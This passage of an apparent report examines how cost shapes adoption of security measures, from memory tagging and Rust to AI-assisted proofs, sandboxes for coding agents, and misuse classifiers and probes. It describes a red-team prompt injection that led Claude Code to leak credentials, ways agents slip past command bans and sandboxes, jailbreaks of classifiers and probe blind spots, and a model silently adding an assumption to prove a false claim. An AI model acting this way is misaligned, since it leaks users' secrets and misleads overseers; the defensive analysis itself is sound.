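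Some of the slowdown came from software. Memcached, a program that many websites use to store data for quick access, ran up to 40% slower on AmpereOne. Linux developers had assumed that a setting turned off tag checks in the core of the operating system. On AmpereOne, it only stopped failed checks from being reported, and the processor kept doing the checks. After Noh and colleagues corrected this, the overhead fell to about 5%. They found no significant slowdown when requests came from another machine over a network, as they would in a data centre.

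An average overhead is therefore a poor guide to who will adopt memory tagging. A firm might accept the overhead if its main program behaves like most of those in the table, but could not if the program behaves like the worst one. The 10% rule does not reflect this difference because it uses averages. Noh and colleagues also found errors in earlier estimates of memory tagging's performance, as well as overheads that those estimates had missed. Engineers can therefore underestimate a protection's overhead as well as overestimate it.

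### Rust in Android

Rust completely fails one of the 2013 conditions because it requires new source code. Szekeres and colleagues dismissed rewriting vulnerable programs in safer languages because there were billions of lines of C and C++. Google avoided most of this rewriting in Android by using Rust for new code and leaving most of the old code alone.

This works because code gets safer with age, as people find and fix its bugs. If engineers fix half of the remaining memory errors in a body of code every three years and nobody adds new ones, only a quarter will remain after six years, even without a rewrite. If programmers keep adding C++ at the old rate, new errors replace those that engineers fix.

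Vander Stoep (2025) reports in *Rust in Android* that memory errors fell below 20% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2025 for the first time, compared with an industry norm of about 70%. The drop cannot all be attributed to Rust, because the figure also covers code in Java and Kotlin, which are memory-safe too, and Android has other protections against memory errors. A share can also fall because people find more vulnerabilities of other kinds.

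Google chose Rust for its security, but found that it also saved developers time. Developers undid medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ changes of those sizes. Rust changes also spent about 25% less time in review and needed about 20% fewer revisions than C++ changes of similar size. If the language caused these differences, Rust takes less work than C++ once a team has learned it, as well as being safer.

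Vander Stoep took several steps to make the comparison fair. He compared changes of similar size, counted only changes by Google's own Android developers, many of whom write both languages, and checked whether the differences lasted as more people used Rust. Several selection effects could remain:

- Teams choose which projects to write in Rust. A new, self-contained component is easier to change safely than an old one with many connections to the rest of the system.
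- Developers who learn a new language early may be more skilled or more careful than their colleagues.
- Rust code in Android is younger than most of the C++, so fewer people have had to work around other people's old decisions.

The rate at which developers undid Rust changes kept falling while Rust overtook C++ in net new code. If enthusiastic early adopters explained the results, Rust's advantage should have shrunk as ordinary developers joined them. That explanation is therefore less likely, but differences in the projects or the age of the code could still explain the results. A better test would assign similar tasks to the two languages at random.

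The review times also suggest that switching to Rust involves a learning period. Rust's advantage in review grew considerably between 2023 and 2024, which Vander Stoep tentatively attributes to the team's growing experience. A company that tried Rust for a year and then measured the result might have seen little benefit.

Vander Stoep also estimates that Rust code in Android has more than 1,000 times fewer memory vulnerabilities per line than C and C++ code. The Rust rate is based on one vulnerability in about 5 million lines, or 0.2 per million, compared with roughly 1,000 per million for C and C++. One vulnerability is very little evidence for a rate. But by a standard statistical calculation, even a true rate of about 1.1 per million would be unlikely to produce only one, and that rate would still be about 900 times lower than the C and C++ figure. The larger problem with the comparison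 is that people have had much longer to find vulnerabilities in the older code.

The one Rust error was in code marked "unsafe", in a library that reads images. Google found it before release. Android's memory allocator, which assigns memory to programs, would have prevented attackers from exploiting it because it surrounds large blocks with pages that no program may access. About 4% of Android's Rust code is in unsafe blocks, so run-time protections are still useful.

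Falling cost only partly explains Android's adoption of Rust. Google paid for training and new tools before it knew that Rust would save time, because it wanted fewer vulnerabilities. The time saved may better explain why Google kept expanding its use of Rust, which it has since brought to firmware, the Linux kernel and parts of Chrome.

### What government guidance added

The US National Security Agency recommended memory-safe languages in November 2022. In December 2023, it joined the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and other agencies in publishing *The Case for Memory Safe Roadmaps*, which urged software makers to publish plans for moving to them. The White House made a similar appeal two months later. In October 2024, CISA and the FBI called it a bad practice to start new products for critical infrastructure in C or C++ when a safer language was readily available.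 They also asked makers of existing products to publish a memory-safety plan by January 1, 2026. All of this was advice, and companies faced no fine for ignoring it.

The guidance came too late to explain Google's first steps. Android already contained some Rust before November 2022, and Chrome turned on its library checks that year. The amount of new Rust in Android grew noticeably in 2023, after the first recommendation, but Google had already decided to use the language.

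Advice without penalties adds nothing to P, the expected penalty in the adoption formula. It can work only through R, reputation, or by informing firms about the benefit. It may have had more effect on companies that sell to the federal government or had never considered the problem. Researchers could measure the effect on federal suppliers by comparing them with similar firms that have no government customers.

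The addition of a hardened standard library to C++26, the 2026 version of the language, fits the claim about cost better. Dargo (2026), in *C++26*, notes that all three major versions of the library already had hardening modes, and that the standard makes them consistent. He calls Google's experience, including the 0.30% overhead, the strongest argument for the change. Sutter, in *Poll*, adds that Apple had also deployed the hardened library across its platforms. *Practical Security in Production* (Dionne, Shavrick and Varlamov, 2025) describes how Google and Apple worked together on it. The standard therefore adopted a low-overhead method that large firms had already tested, although official concern about C++ may have made its designers more receptive.

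The US government has also tried to lower the cost of rewriting code in safer languages. In 2024, its defence research agency, DARPA, announced TRACTOR, a programme to translate C code into Rust automatically.

### Translating old code with AI

Using Rust only for new code leaves the old C and C++ in place. AI models could make rewriting the old code affordable, since they can translate code much faster than people. Google suggests that its stricter style of C++ could eventually make automated translation easier, because it makes C++ more like safer languages.

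Rust's compiler checks the translated program for memory errors, so an AI model that makes such a mistake usually gets an error message and can try again. This protection is weaker if the model puts much of the program in unsafe blocks, as a very literal translation from C tends to require. The compiler also can't check whether the new program does the same thing as the old one, so a memory-safe translation of tax software could still calculate the wrong tax.

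Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, recommend a cheap test for checking an AI model's translation of a program into a mathematical description. Engineers feed the same automatically generated inputs to both versions and compare the results. The same test would catch some bad translations from C to Rust, but it cannot prove that the two programs always agree.

### Proofs instead of checks

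Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a program has a certain property, such as never accessing memory out of bounds. It adds no run-time overhead, because a program that can never make the error doesn't need to check for it. The obstacle has been the amount of engineering work. Experts needed about 20 person-years to verify the roughly 8,700 lines of C in seL4, the core of a small operating system, which is about 435 lines per person per year.

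Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) shows how much AI has reduced this work. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had proved security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

The project started from fuzz tests, which developers already use to feed random inputs to a program and see whether it crashes. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) explains that the system automatically turned each fuzz test into a formal specification, a precise statement of what the proof must establish. Claude then proved that the test would not crash on any input up to 64 MB, whereas fuzzing can only try a sample of inputs. The proofs came to about 180 million lines in Rocq, a language for computer-checkable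 proofs. A typical program had about 18,000 machine instructions and needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or 33 lines per instruction.

No person could review so much text, but human review is unnecessary. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it does not matter if an AI model writes nonsense in a proof, because a small, reliable program rejects any invalid step and the model can try again. This makes proofs an unusually good use of AI models that still make mistakes.

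While writing the proofs, Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, according to OpenNET. One was a buffer overflow (a kind of out-of-bounds error) in libexpat, a library that reads XML files.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) notes that the proofs cover only 239 specified ways into the libraries, so a program that uses a library in some other way gets no guarantee. The proofs also assume a mathematical model of Linux and of RISC-V, a processor design much less common than the x86 design in most PCs and servers.

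A week later, Leip (2026) announced in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* a proof covering the complete behaviour of an ordinary x86 Linux program. The security firm Zellic and its partner V12 produced it by combining AI models with human experts. Like Anthropic, they worked on the compiled program rather than its source code, so the proof holds even if the compiler has bugs. Leip writes that x86 is notably harder to model than RISC-V.

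Even when proofs are cheaper, people still have to decide what to prove. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a company that sells verification, argue that specifications are now the bottleneck. In one test they describe, AI models wrote formal descriptions of real systems that were almost perfect in syntax but matched the actual code only about 46% of the time. In another, a model had to formalise a false statement that begins by assuming 3^x = 5. The model added the requirement that x be a whole number, without flagging it. No whole number satisfies the equation, so anything can be proved from that assumption, including the false statement.

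Engineers can use much the same memory-safety specification for almost every program, because almost every program should be free of out-of-bounds errors. Specifying what a bank's payment system should do is far harder. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about verification but warns that verified systems can still have bugs. For example, a program proven never to crash could still send money to the wrong account.

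The cost of proofs has fallen so recently that it is too early to know how many firms will use them. Leaving bugs unfixed is also becoming more dangerous, because AI models find vulnerabilities faster than people repair them. By November 2, 2026, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to open-source projects and knew of patches for 629, or about 12%. Attackers can use AI to search the same code. If more firms start using proofs, the lower cost will be only one possible reason, because the private benefit B is also rising.

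## Isolating AI agents: when a safety measure saves time

The protections for browsers and memory slow programs down, use memory or take up engineers' time. Isolating an AI agent from the rest of a computer has the same kinds of drawbacks, but it can save users more time than it takes, because they no longer have to approve each of the agent's commands.

### Why agents need boundaries

In a coding agent, a model chooses a command, a program runs it, and the model reads the result before choosing the next one. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* warns that these commands run with the user's permissions. An agent that can run a project's tests can therefore also delete the user's photos or send a file of passwords to a stranger.

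An agent might take a harmful action because it misunderstood a request, or because of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as a web page. Labs train models to resist these attacks, but training only makes harmful actions less likely. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) describes an internal exercise in which a researcher tricked a colleague into giving a malicious prompt to Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The prompt looked like routine instructions, but one step told Claude to send the colleague's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the request came from the user, a classifier had little basis for flagging it. A boundary that kept the credentials out of reach, or blocked the outgoing message, would have prevented the leak regardless of who made the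 request.

Banning particular commands is a poor substitute for isolation. Zed, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, gives the example of a rule against commands that start with "git", a tool for tracking changes to code. An agent can get around the rule by writing and running a script that calls git. An operating system can instead block every attempt to change git's files, whatever command the agent uses.

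A sandbox has to restrict access to both files and the network. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains that an agent with unrestricted network access could send out a user's secret keys, and one that can change any file could escape the sandbox and regain network access.

### Five ways to isolate an agent

Programs rely on the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open files and use the network. Isolation methods differ mainly in whether the agent's commands use the kernel of the computer they run on (the host) or a separate kernel.

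- In a process sandbox, commands run as ordinary programs on the host, and its kernel refuses any action that breaks a set of rules. Macs come with a tool for this called Seatbelt. Linux users can install one called bubblewrap.
- A container gives commands their own set of files but shares the host's kernel. As *Tracekit Box* (2026) points out, a kernel bug therefore affects every container on the machine.
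- gVisor, a Google tool, puts a second kernel between a container and the host. This kernel runs as an ordinary program and intercepts the container's requests.
- A lightweight virtual machine, or microVM, has its own kernel and a minimal set of simulated hardware. Amazon's Firecracker runs machines of this kind.
- A full virtual machine simulates a complete computer with its own operating system.

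The table gives approximate startup times from Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Sandlock*.

| Method | Kernel | Time to start | Setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox (bubblewrap) | Host's | 30 ms | None on a Mac, usually one package on Linux |
| Container (Docker, without administrator rights) | Host's | 300 ms | Docker and a file containing the project's tools |
| gVisor | Its own, on top of the host's | 200 ms | A container system and gVisor |
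| MicroVM (Firecracker) | Its own | 100 ms | Hardware support for virtual machines, plus a small Linux system |
| Full virtual machine | Its own | Usually longest | A complete operating system |

Wang and Zheng built a competing process sandbox that starts in about 6 ms, and they report detailed measurements only for that sandbox and Docker. Their Firecracker figure is at least consistent with the 125 ms limit that Amazon Web Services (2019) advertised.

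Startup time matters most if the agent starts a new sandbox for each command. At 30 commands a minute, a 300 ms startup would take up nine seconds of every minute, while a 30 ms startup would take up less than one. An agent can also keep one container open for a whole session and wait for startup only once.

Most of these delays are hard to notice because the model takes much longer to respond. *Caging the Agents*, a 2026 paper on running agents in healthcare, reports that gVisor added 2–5 ms to each new network connection, while the model took 500–3,000 ms to respond. Reading files in sequence took 20–40% longer, but this did not noticeably slow the agents. An agent that compiles large programs reads many more files and might slow down more.

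Virtual machines need a second operating system in memory, unlike process sandboxes and containers. The program that runs the virtual machine also uses memory. *Firecracker*, Colyer's (2020) summary of Amazon's research paper, puts this at about 3 MB per machine for Firecracker and 131 MB for QEMU, which is older and more general. Firecracker's weak point was slow disk access.

Memory is a larger expense for a company that runs many agents in the cloud. *TideSand* (2026) shows that agents use the processor in bursts but keep their memory between bursts. A lab running 10,000 agents with 2 GB each would need 20 TB of memory, even while most of them were waiting for a model to respond. One system that *TideSand* describes, AgentZip, compresses an agent's memory during that wait.

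For a single developer, setup is usually a bigger obstacle than speed or memory. Thoughtworks' *Sandboxed execution for coding agents* (2026) lists what a useful sandbox needs, including everything required to build and test the project and a secure way to log in to outside services. Docker (2026) says containers become awkward when the agent itself has to run Docker, and offers a free microVM product as the solution.

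### How a sandbox replaces approval prompts

When Anthropic launched Claude Code, the agent could read files freely but had to ask before changing a file, running a command or using the network. Users approved about 93% of these requests, and within weeks they showed signs of approval fatigue, paying less attention to each request as the requests piled up.

Most permission requests are harmless, so a high approval rate does not by itself prove that users are careless. But Anthropic later found that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed and only 3% of individual permission requests. Paid testers in its experiment blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after seeing 50 or more prompts.

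Anthropic then added an optional process sandbox. Inside it, Claude can read files and edit those in the project folder, but it has no network access by default. Most commands that stay within these limits run without a prompt. Anthropic reports that the sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%.

A sandbox can save more time than it takes to set up and run, as an invented example shows. Suppose a developer sees 100 prompts a day and spends ten seconds on each. Removing 84 of them saves 14 minutes. If the agent runs 1,000 commands a day and the sandbox adds 30 ms to each, the total delay is 30 seconds. The developer saves 13.5 minutes a day overall, which would make up for two hours of setup in about nine working days.

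The total cost C in the adoption formula is then negative, so the developer would gain from the sandbox even if it prevented no harm and nobody else cared whether they used it.

Fewer prompts might also make the remaining ones more effective. A developer who would have seen 100 prompts in one session sees 16 instead, so never reaches the point at which Anthropic's testers did worst. This assumes the testers tired because of the number of prompts, and not just the length of the session.

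Being able to leave the agent alone probably matters more than the time saved on clicking. An agent that asks for permission just after its user goes home will wait until morning. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, inside the company. The sandbox allowed 9,280 of them without any review. The other 720 needed permission to cross its boundary and would each have interrupted a person. OpenAI sent these to a second AI agent, which approved 713 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals, so it stopped to ask a person only three times.

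The sandbox also made the second agent cheaper to run, since that agent had to review only 7.2% of actions. The sandbox acted like the cheap first screen in a cascade, but it enforced a fixed boundary instead of estimating which actions were dangerous.

These figures come from companies that sell agents, and the savings depend on how people worked before. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, reports that its sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones, less than half the 84% reduction Anthropic reports. Cursor's users may already have allowed many commands to run without approval, leaving fewer prompts for the sandbox to remove.

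### When the alternative is no protection

A sandbox saves time only for people who would otherwise answer permission prompts. Claude Code users can start the agent in a mode that skips these prompts, and Anthropic found that 25% of interactive sessions began this way. For these users, the sandbox removes almost no interruptions and may add some. Security benefits aside, it leaves them worse off, just as site isolation does for browser users.

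Many other users had weakened the prompts without turning them off. By June 2026, nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt. For 43% of users, the rule covered a tool such as Python, which can run almost any command. Trębacz and colleagues saw the same habit among a sizable minority of OpenAI's staff.

People also give an agent more freedom as they get used to it. New users let Claude Code run without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder, and Anthropic found that experienced users did so about twice as often.

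Comparing a sandbox only with careful human review is therefore misleading. Frequent prompts lead some people to go without protection, and a sandbox that interrupts them less might prevent that. But it might also encourage people who used to review each action to give the agent wider permissions.

### Costs that remained

Anthropic uses stronger isolation for people who are less able to judge an agent's commands. Claude Cowork, its agent for general office work, originally ran in a full virtual machine on the user's computer. It could access only the files in a folder the user chose to share, and passwords and other credentials stayed outside the virtual machine. Most office workers cannot tell whether a complicated command is safe, so asking them to approve it would have offered little protection.

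The virtual machine caused reliability problems. Inside it, Anthropic had put the agent loop, the program that passes messages between the model and its tools. Any failure during startup made Cowork unusable and left Claude unable to help the user fix the problem. Anthropic moved the loop outside but continued to run the agent's code inside. It says this had little effect on security, because the virtual machine still controls which files and network addresses the code can reach.

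Anthropic also moved some of the connectors that link Claude to other programs out of the virtual machine, giving up some isolation for reliability and convenience. Updates to the virtual machine could break these connectors, and some needed to work with software on the host, such as a database. Anthropic now treats them like any other program that a user chooses to install, and company administrators decide which ones to allow.

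Isolation also interfered with other security measures. Many companies monitor employees' computers with software that looks for signs of an attack. This software could detect that Cowork's virtual machine was running but not what happened inside it. Anthropic lets administrators collect event logs afterwards but concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring. A company that has to monitor everything on its computers might need to reject Cowork because it is isolated.

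Process sandboxes have less dramatic problems, but users run into them more often. Anthropic calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance" because users have to configure it for each new capability, and tasks that need the network or the host break the isolation. In *Deep dive on sandbox*, a Cursor user, sergey-ltk, complained that the sandbox confused the model with failed commands and then asked for approval anyway. He had turned it off. Cursor's staff replied that even a model with special tools for editing files often edits them with ordinary commands, and that the sandbox limits the damage when the model makes a mistake.

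Another user, in *Documentation feedback*, traced a delay to one line in a settings file that hid all files of a certain type from the agent. In a project with tens of thousands of files, a trivial command could take several minutes to start. Without that line, it started almost instantly. Two complaints are too few to show how common such problems are, but they show why a 30 ms average would not persuade everybody.

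Users also have to find out whether a sandbox is any good. In *How we contain Claude across products*, a blog post about Anthropic's account, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) complains that few sandbox makers document their products well enough for him to know how far to trust them. Anthropic's account persuaded him to try its sandbox properly, about seven months after the company released it.

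No method of isolation is perfect, and agents have sometimes got around their boundaries. In Anthropic's experience, widely used tools such as gVisor held up, while the parts the company wrote itself were more likely to fail. A shared tool can be safer as well as cheaper because many more people have tested it.

### On by default, optional or turned off

AI companies consistently isolate agents that run on the companies' own servers. On claude.ai, Claude writes and runs code in a gVisor container. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that the cloud version of Codex runs in isolated containers, normally without internet access while the agent is working.

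A company that runs customers' agents in the cloud benefits directly from isolating them, because otherwise one customer's agent could damage the company's systems or read another customer's data. Isolation also causes less friction in the cloud, because an agent there doesn't need to reach everything on the user's computer.

On users' own computers, practice varies more. The table shows the situation in late 2026.

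| Product | Isolation for local commands | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Codex | Process sandbox | On by default |
| Anthropic's Claude Code | Process sandbox | Optional |
| Anthropic's Claude Cowork | Virtual machine | Built in |
| Cursor | Process sandbox | Commands run in it automatically, but users can choose another mode |
| Zed | Process sandbox | On by default since version 1.14 |

Google's Gemini coding agent and xAI's Grok Build also have their own sandboxes, according to Prasakis (2026), in *SideKernel*.

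Codex users can turn off both the sandbox and the approval prompts with a single option, nicknamed "yolo", but OpenAI's documentation advises against it. OpenAI requires its own employees to keep Codex in the sandbox, through settings they cannot override (OpenAI, 2026). Companies that use Claude Code can likewise force its sandbox on for all their developers.

Even when a sandbox is on, it may cover only part of what an agent does. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's built-in sandbox restricts shell commands but not the agent's file-editing tools or its connectors. It also doesn't work directly on Windows, whereas Codex has a Windows version of its sandbox. Zed's sandbox doesn't restrict the file-editing tool either. A malicious agent could use that tool to add harmful code to a project and wait for the user to run it outside the sandbox.

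There is much less evidence about how many people use these sandboxes. In an informal survey, Prasakis found that fewer than 40% of 68 coding-agent users ran their agents in one. He recruited people through his professional network, a startup community in Zurich and Georgia Tech, so the result may not hold for developers in general. Some respondents may also have used Codex or Cursor without realising that a sandbox was on, so the survey may underestimate use.

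Anthropic's figure of 25% for sessions that skip prompts doesn't show how many agents run without isolation either, because the company's documentation tells users to skip prompts only inside a container, virtual machine or similar boundary. Presumably only some users follow this advice. At most, these numbers show that many people still ran agents without isolation in 2026, although almost every major coding tool offered it.

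### Cheap isolation or demand for autonomy?

The basic tools for isolating agents were available long before coding agents became popular. Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing* notes that Chrome and Apple's own applications already relied on Seatbelt. Amazon had used Firecracker since 2018. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker et al., 2020) explains that Amazon needed strong isolation with little overhead because it ran many customers' programs on the same machines. By 2020, Firecracker was handling trillions of requests a month.

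A fall in the price of isolation therefore cannot explain why coding tools adopted it in 2025 and 2026. Demand had grown for agents that could work for long periods. Anthropic reported that the share of projects with signs of coding-agent activity on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, had more than doubled since late 2025. As with American tractors, adoption rose sharply long after the technology had become affordable.

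The companies' own explanations fit this account. OpenAI's *Sandbox* says the sandbox reduces approval fatigue, and Docker advertises its product as a way to run agents unsupervised. Marketing is weak evidence of why a company built something, but it shows what the company expects customers to want.

Ease of setup still mattered, because many developers would probably have kept the prompts or turned them off if their only choice had been a full virtual machine that took hours to set up. Isolation then became easier to set up partly because developers were adopting it, as demand for autonomous agents led companies to simplify it. Anthropic released its process sandbox as free software for other developers, and Docker packaged microVMs for people who had never set one up.

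Codex and Claude Code both use Seatbelt on Macs and bubblewrap on Linux, so their sandboxes should have similar running overhead. Yet OpenAI turned its sandbox on by default, while Anthropic left its own optional and instead defaulted to auto mode, in which a classifier reviews risky actions. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, a 2026 guide, reports that auto mode has since become the normal starting mode on every plan.

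Anthropic pays to run the classifier for most subscribers, whereas a process sandbox adds only milliseconds of delay on the user's own computer. Anthropic made the classifier the default despite this expense, apparently because it required less work from users. It also accepted weaker guarantees, since a classifier can misjudge an action that a sandbox would have blocked. The choice supports the claim about cost if "cheap" includes requiring little work from users, but counts against it if "cheap" means only low running overhead.

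## Misuse classifiers at AI labs: how the overhead fell and what followed

Auto mode's classifier checks what an agent does on a user's computer. Labs also run classifiers on ordinary conversations to stop people from using a model to make biological weapons or break into computer networks. Anthropic reported a compute overhead of 23.7% for such a system in early 2025 and about 1% a year later. It has also disclosed much about what it deployed and when, so this case is a direct test of whether falling costs change what an AI lab adopts.

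### Why labs use a separate classifier

Labs train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but people keep finding jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get the model to answer anyway. When Anthropic tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak prompts, the model blocked only 14% on its own. When classifiers also checked the requests and answers, the combined system blocked more than 95%.

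*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues) gives two reasons not to build all of this resistance into the main model. Doing so could have side effects on the model's other work, and the resistance would be harder to patch when somebody finds a new jailbreak. A lab can retrain a separate classifier without changing the model its customers use.

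Anthropic calls its misuse classifiers Constitutional Classifiers because their training starts from a "constitution", a list of what is and isn't allowed. The list allows recipes for mustard, for example, but not for mustard gas. Claude uses it to write many allowed and disallowed requests and answers, and Anthropic translates some into other languages or rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks. The classifiers learn from these examples. To cover a new danger, Anthropic can change the list and repeat the process.

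Misuse classifiers need compute because they process the main model's inputs and outputs. Checking everything with a model as capable as the main one could double a lab's computing bill. Classifiers also inconvenience users when they block harmless requests.

Most of the requests a classifier blocks will be harmless, even if its error rate is low, because dangerous requests are rare. Suppose one request in 100,000 is dangerous, and a classifier catches all of those but also blocks 0.38% of the harmless ones. It will block about 380 harmless requests for every dangerous one. If it blocks only 0.05% of the harmless ones, that number falls to about 50.

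### The first version

Over two months, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak of Anthropic's prototype, a single strategy that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. Nobody found one, but the prototype refused too many harmless requests and used too much compute to be practical.

An improved version, which Anthropic published in February 2025, increased compute by 23.7% and the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. The increase in refusals amounted to only about 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations and was not statistically significant. In a public challenge that month, nobody got past all eight questions for the first five days. Four people then did, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

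An overhead of 23.7% is more than twice the 10% that software firms supposedly tolerate. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham et al., 2026), the paper on the redesign, says that the overhead and the refusals had made the system less practical to deploy.

### A redesign that first raised the cost

The old system used one classifier for requests and a smaller one for answers. The answer classifier did not receive the request, so it could miss an answer that looked harmless on its own but was dangerous in context. Anthropic replaced both with an "exchange classifier", which takes in the request and then checks the answer against it as the main model writes. It had to be larger than the old answer classifier, which raised compute by 50%.

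The table shows how each stage of the redesign performed. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the eight test questions.

| System | Compute (old system = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities per million test queries | Real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
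| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

Anthropic built the cascade described earlier to reduce the compute its classifiers used. The first classifier uses 33% of the compute that running the second on every exchange would take. The second sees only a tenth of exchanges, so it adds 10%, for a total of 43%, or a 2.3-fold saving. Total compute fell 5.4-fold, and much of the additional saving came from basing the second classifier on Claude Haiku 4.5 instead of Haiku 3.5, and from more efficient software. Cunningham and colleagues credit the updated classifier alone with a threefold saving. The two savings multiply to about seven, not 5.4, so the rounded figures can't all be exact, but the newer model probably saved at least as much as the cascade did.

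Anthropic sells Haiku for all kinds of work and would have improved it even without demand for misuse classifiers. Part of the fall in price therefore came from general progress in AI, which makes it better evidence that lower costs change what labs adopt.

Most of the remaining overhead came from the lightweight classifier. Passing on 5% of exchanges instead of 10% would have reduced the total only from 0.43 to 0.38, so Anthropic needed a first screening that used less compute.

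### How a probe works

When a model processes text, it computes thousands of numbers, its activations, for every token (a word or part of a word). A linear probe uses these numbers to estimate the probability that an exchange is harmful:

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations and w is a list of weights, one for each activation, which the probe learns in training. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results, along with a constant b. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns the sum into a probability between 0 and 1. A sum of 0 gives 50%, and a sum of 3 gives about 95%.

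The probe adds very little computation because the main model already has to compute h to answer. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues using Google's open Gemma 3 models, a probe that reads every layer of the 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier based on the 4-billion-parameter version needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

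Training the probe is harder than running it. The probe has to score each token as the answer appears, but each training example has only one label for the whole text. A harmful answer may begin with several harmless sentences, and ordinary training would penalise the probe for giving them low scores. Anthropic's method gives most weight to the tokens the probe already scores highest, so low scores on a harmless opening add little penalty. It also averages the scores over 16 tokens, which stops one odd word from triggering an alarm.

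In the final system, the probe screens every exchange and passes about 5.5% of them to the more compute-intensive classifier. This takes about 5.5% of the compute needed to run that classifier on every exchange, compared with 43% for the earlier cascade, which matches the eightfold saving that Cunningham and colleagues report. The system combines the probe's and classifier's scores for the exchanges that are passed on, since the two tend to make different mistakes.

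The paper's headline figure is a 40-fold reduction in compute relative to the exchange classifier, which used more compute than the old system. The final system uses about 29 times less compute than the old one.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives the new overhead as roughly 1% if the system is applied to Claude Opus 4. The original 23.7% was for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is cheaper to run. The same classifier adds a smaller percentage to the cost of running a more expensive model, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. However, 3.5% of the original overhead would be 0.8%, so most of the fall must be real.

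The redesign reduced the refusal rate on real traffic by about a third, from 0.073% to 0.05%, according to the table. Anthropic reports an 87% drop because it compares the new rate with its original estimate of 0.38%. That estimate was imprecise, and Anthropic had already reduced false alarms before it first deployed the classifiers. The final system refuses slightly more than the cascade without a probe.

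### Did the cheaper system get weaker?

A first stage that uses little compute could be a weak point, because an attacker who fools it never reaches the classifier that uses more. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues raised this concern when they first studied probes for the task in 2025. Their probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the main model, but nobody had yet attacked the probes directly.

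Testers later spent an estimated 1,736 hours trying to break the final system. In about 198,000 attempts, they found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. That is the lowest vulnerability rate in the table, but it rests on a single discovery. If the final system had been as easy to break as the old one, testers would have found an average of 3.7 vulnerabilities in that many attempts, and one or none about 12% of the time. The test questions, rewards and protected models also changed between rounds. The results make it unlikely that Anthropic's savings came with a large loss of protection, but they are weaker evidence that protection improved.

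Whether anyone finds a universal jailbreak also depends on who is looking. Nobody in the paid programme found one for the cascade without probes either, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

### Google's probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that screen prompts to Google's model for cyberattack requests. These requests are hard to identify because attackers and defenders often ask similar questions. Running a probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as having Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's cheaper language models, classify each prompt.

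On its own, the selected probe did slightly worse than Flash, with an overall error of 2.64% compared with 2.04%. Overall error counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack because attacks are rare. On harmless security questions, the probe wrongly flagged 7%, compared with 14% for Flash.

In Google's cascade, the probe decides alone when its score is very high or very low and leaves the uncertain cases to Flash. Sending Flash about 8% of cases gave a lower error than using either one alone. Even a cascade that cost a fiftieth as much to run as Flash did better than Flash. The margins of error are wide, though, and Kramár and colleagues warn against reading much into small differences. For adoption, it matters more that a lab can get about the same accuracy as Flash at a small fraction of the cost.

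Google has put probes of this kind into production, but it first had to make them work on long prompts. A simple probe that averaged its scores over the whole prompt missed 14% of attacks in short prompts and 99% in very long ones, because a harmful request hidden among hundreds of thousands of harmless words barely changes the average. The probe the researchers selected averages scores over ten tokens at a time and uses the highest average. It missed 3% of attacks in long prompts. Training a probe on long prompts also worked, but the training cost 22 times as much.

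The selected probe remained weak against disguised requests. When another AI model rewrote attacks to hide their purpose, the probe missed 42% of them and Flash missed 21%. Both missed 8.6% of ordinary short attacks, so a lab that compared them only on those would not have noticed the difference.

### From a score to an alarm

A probe can be good at ranking cases by risk and still be a poor alarm. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) tested whether probes could predict if a small AI agent would obey a malicious instruction it had just read, hidden in a tool's output. Given one attempt in which the agent obeyed and one in which it didn't, the probe gave the first a higher score 92% of the time. But at a threshold meant to limit false alarms to 5% of cases, the probe caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed at least once.

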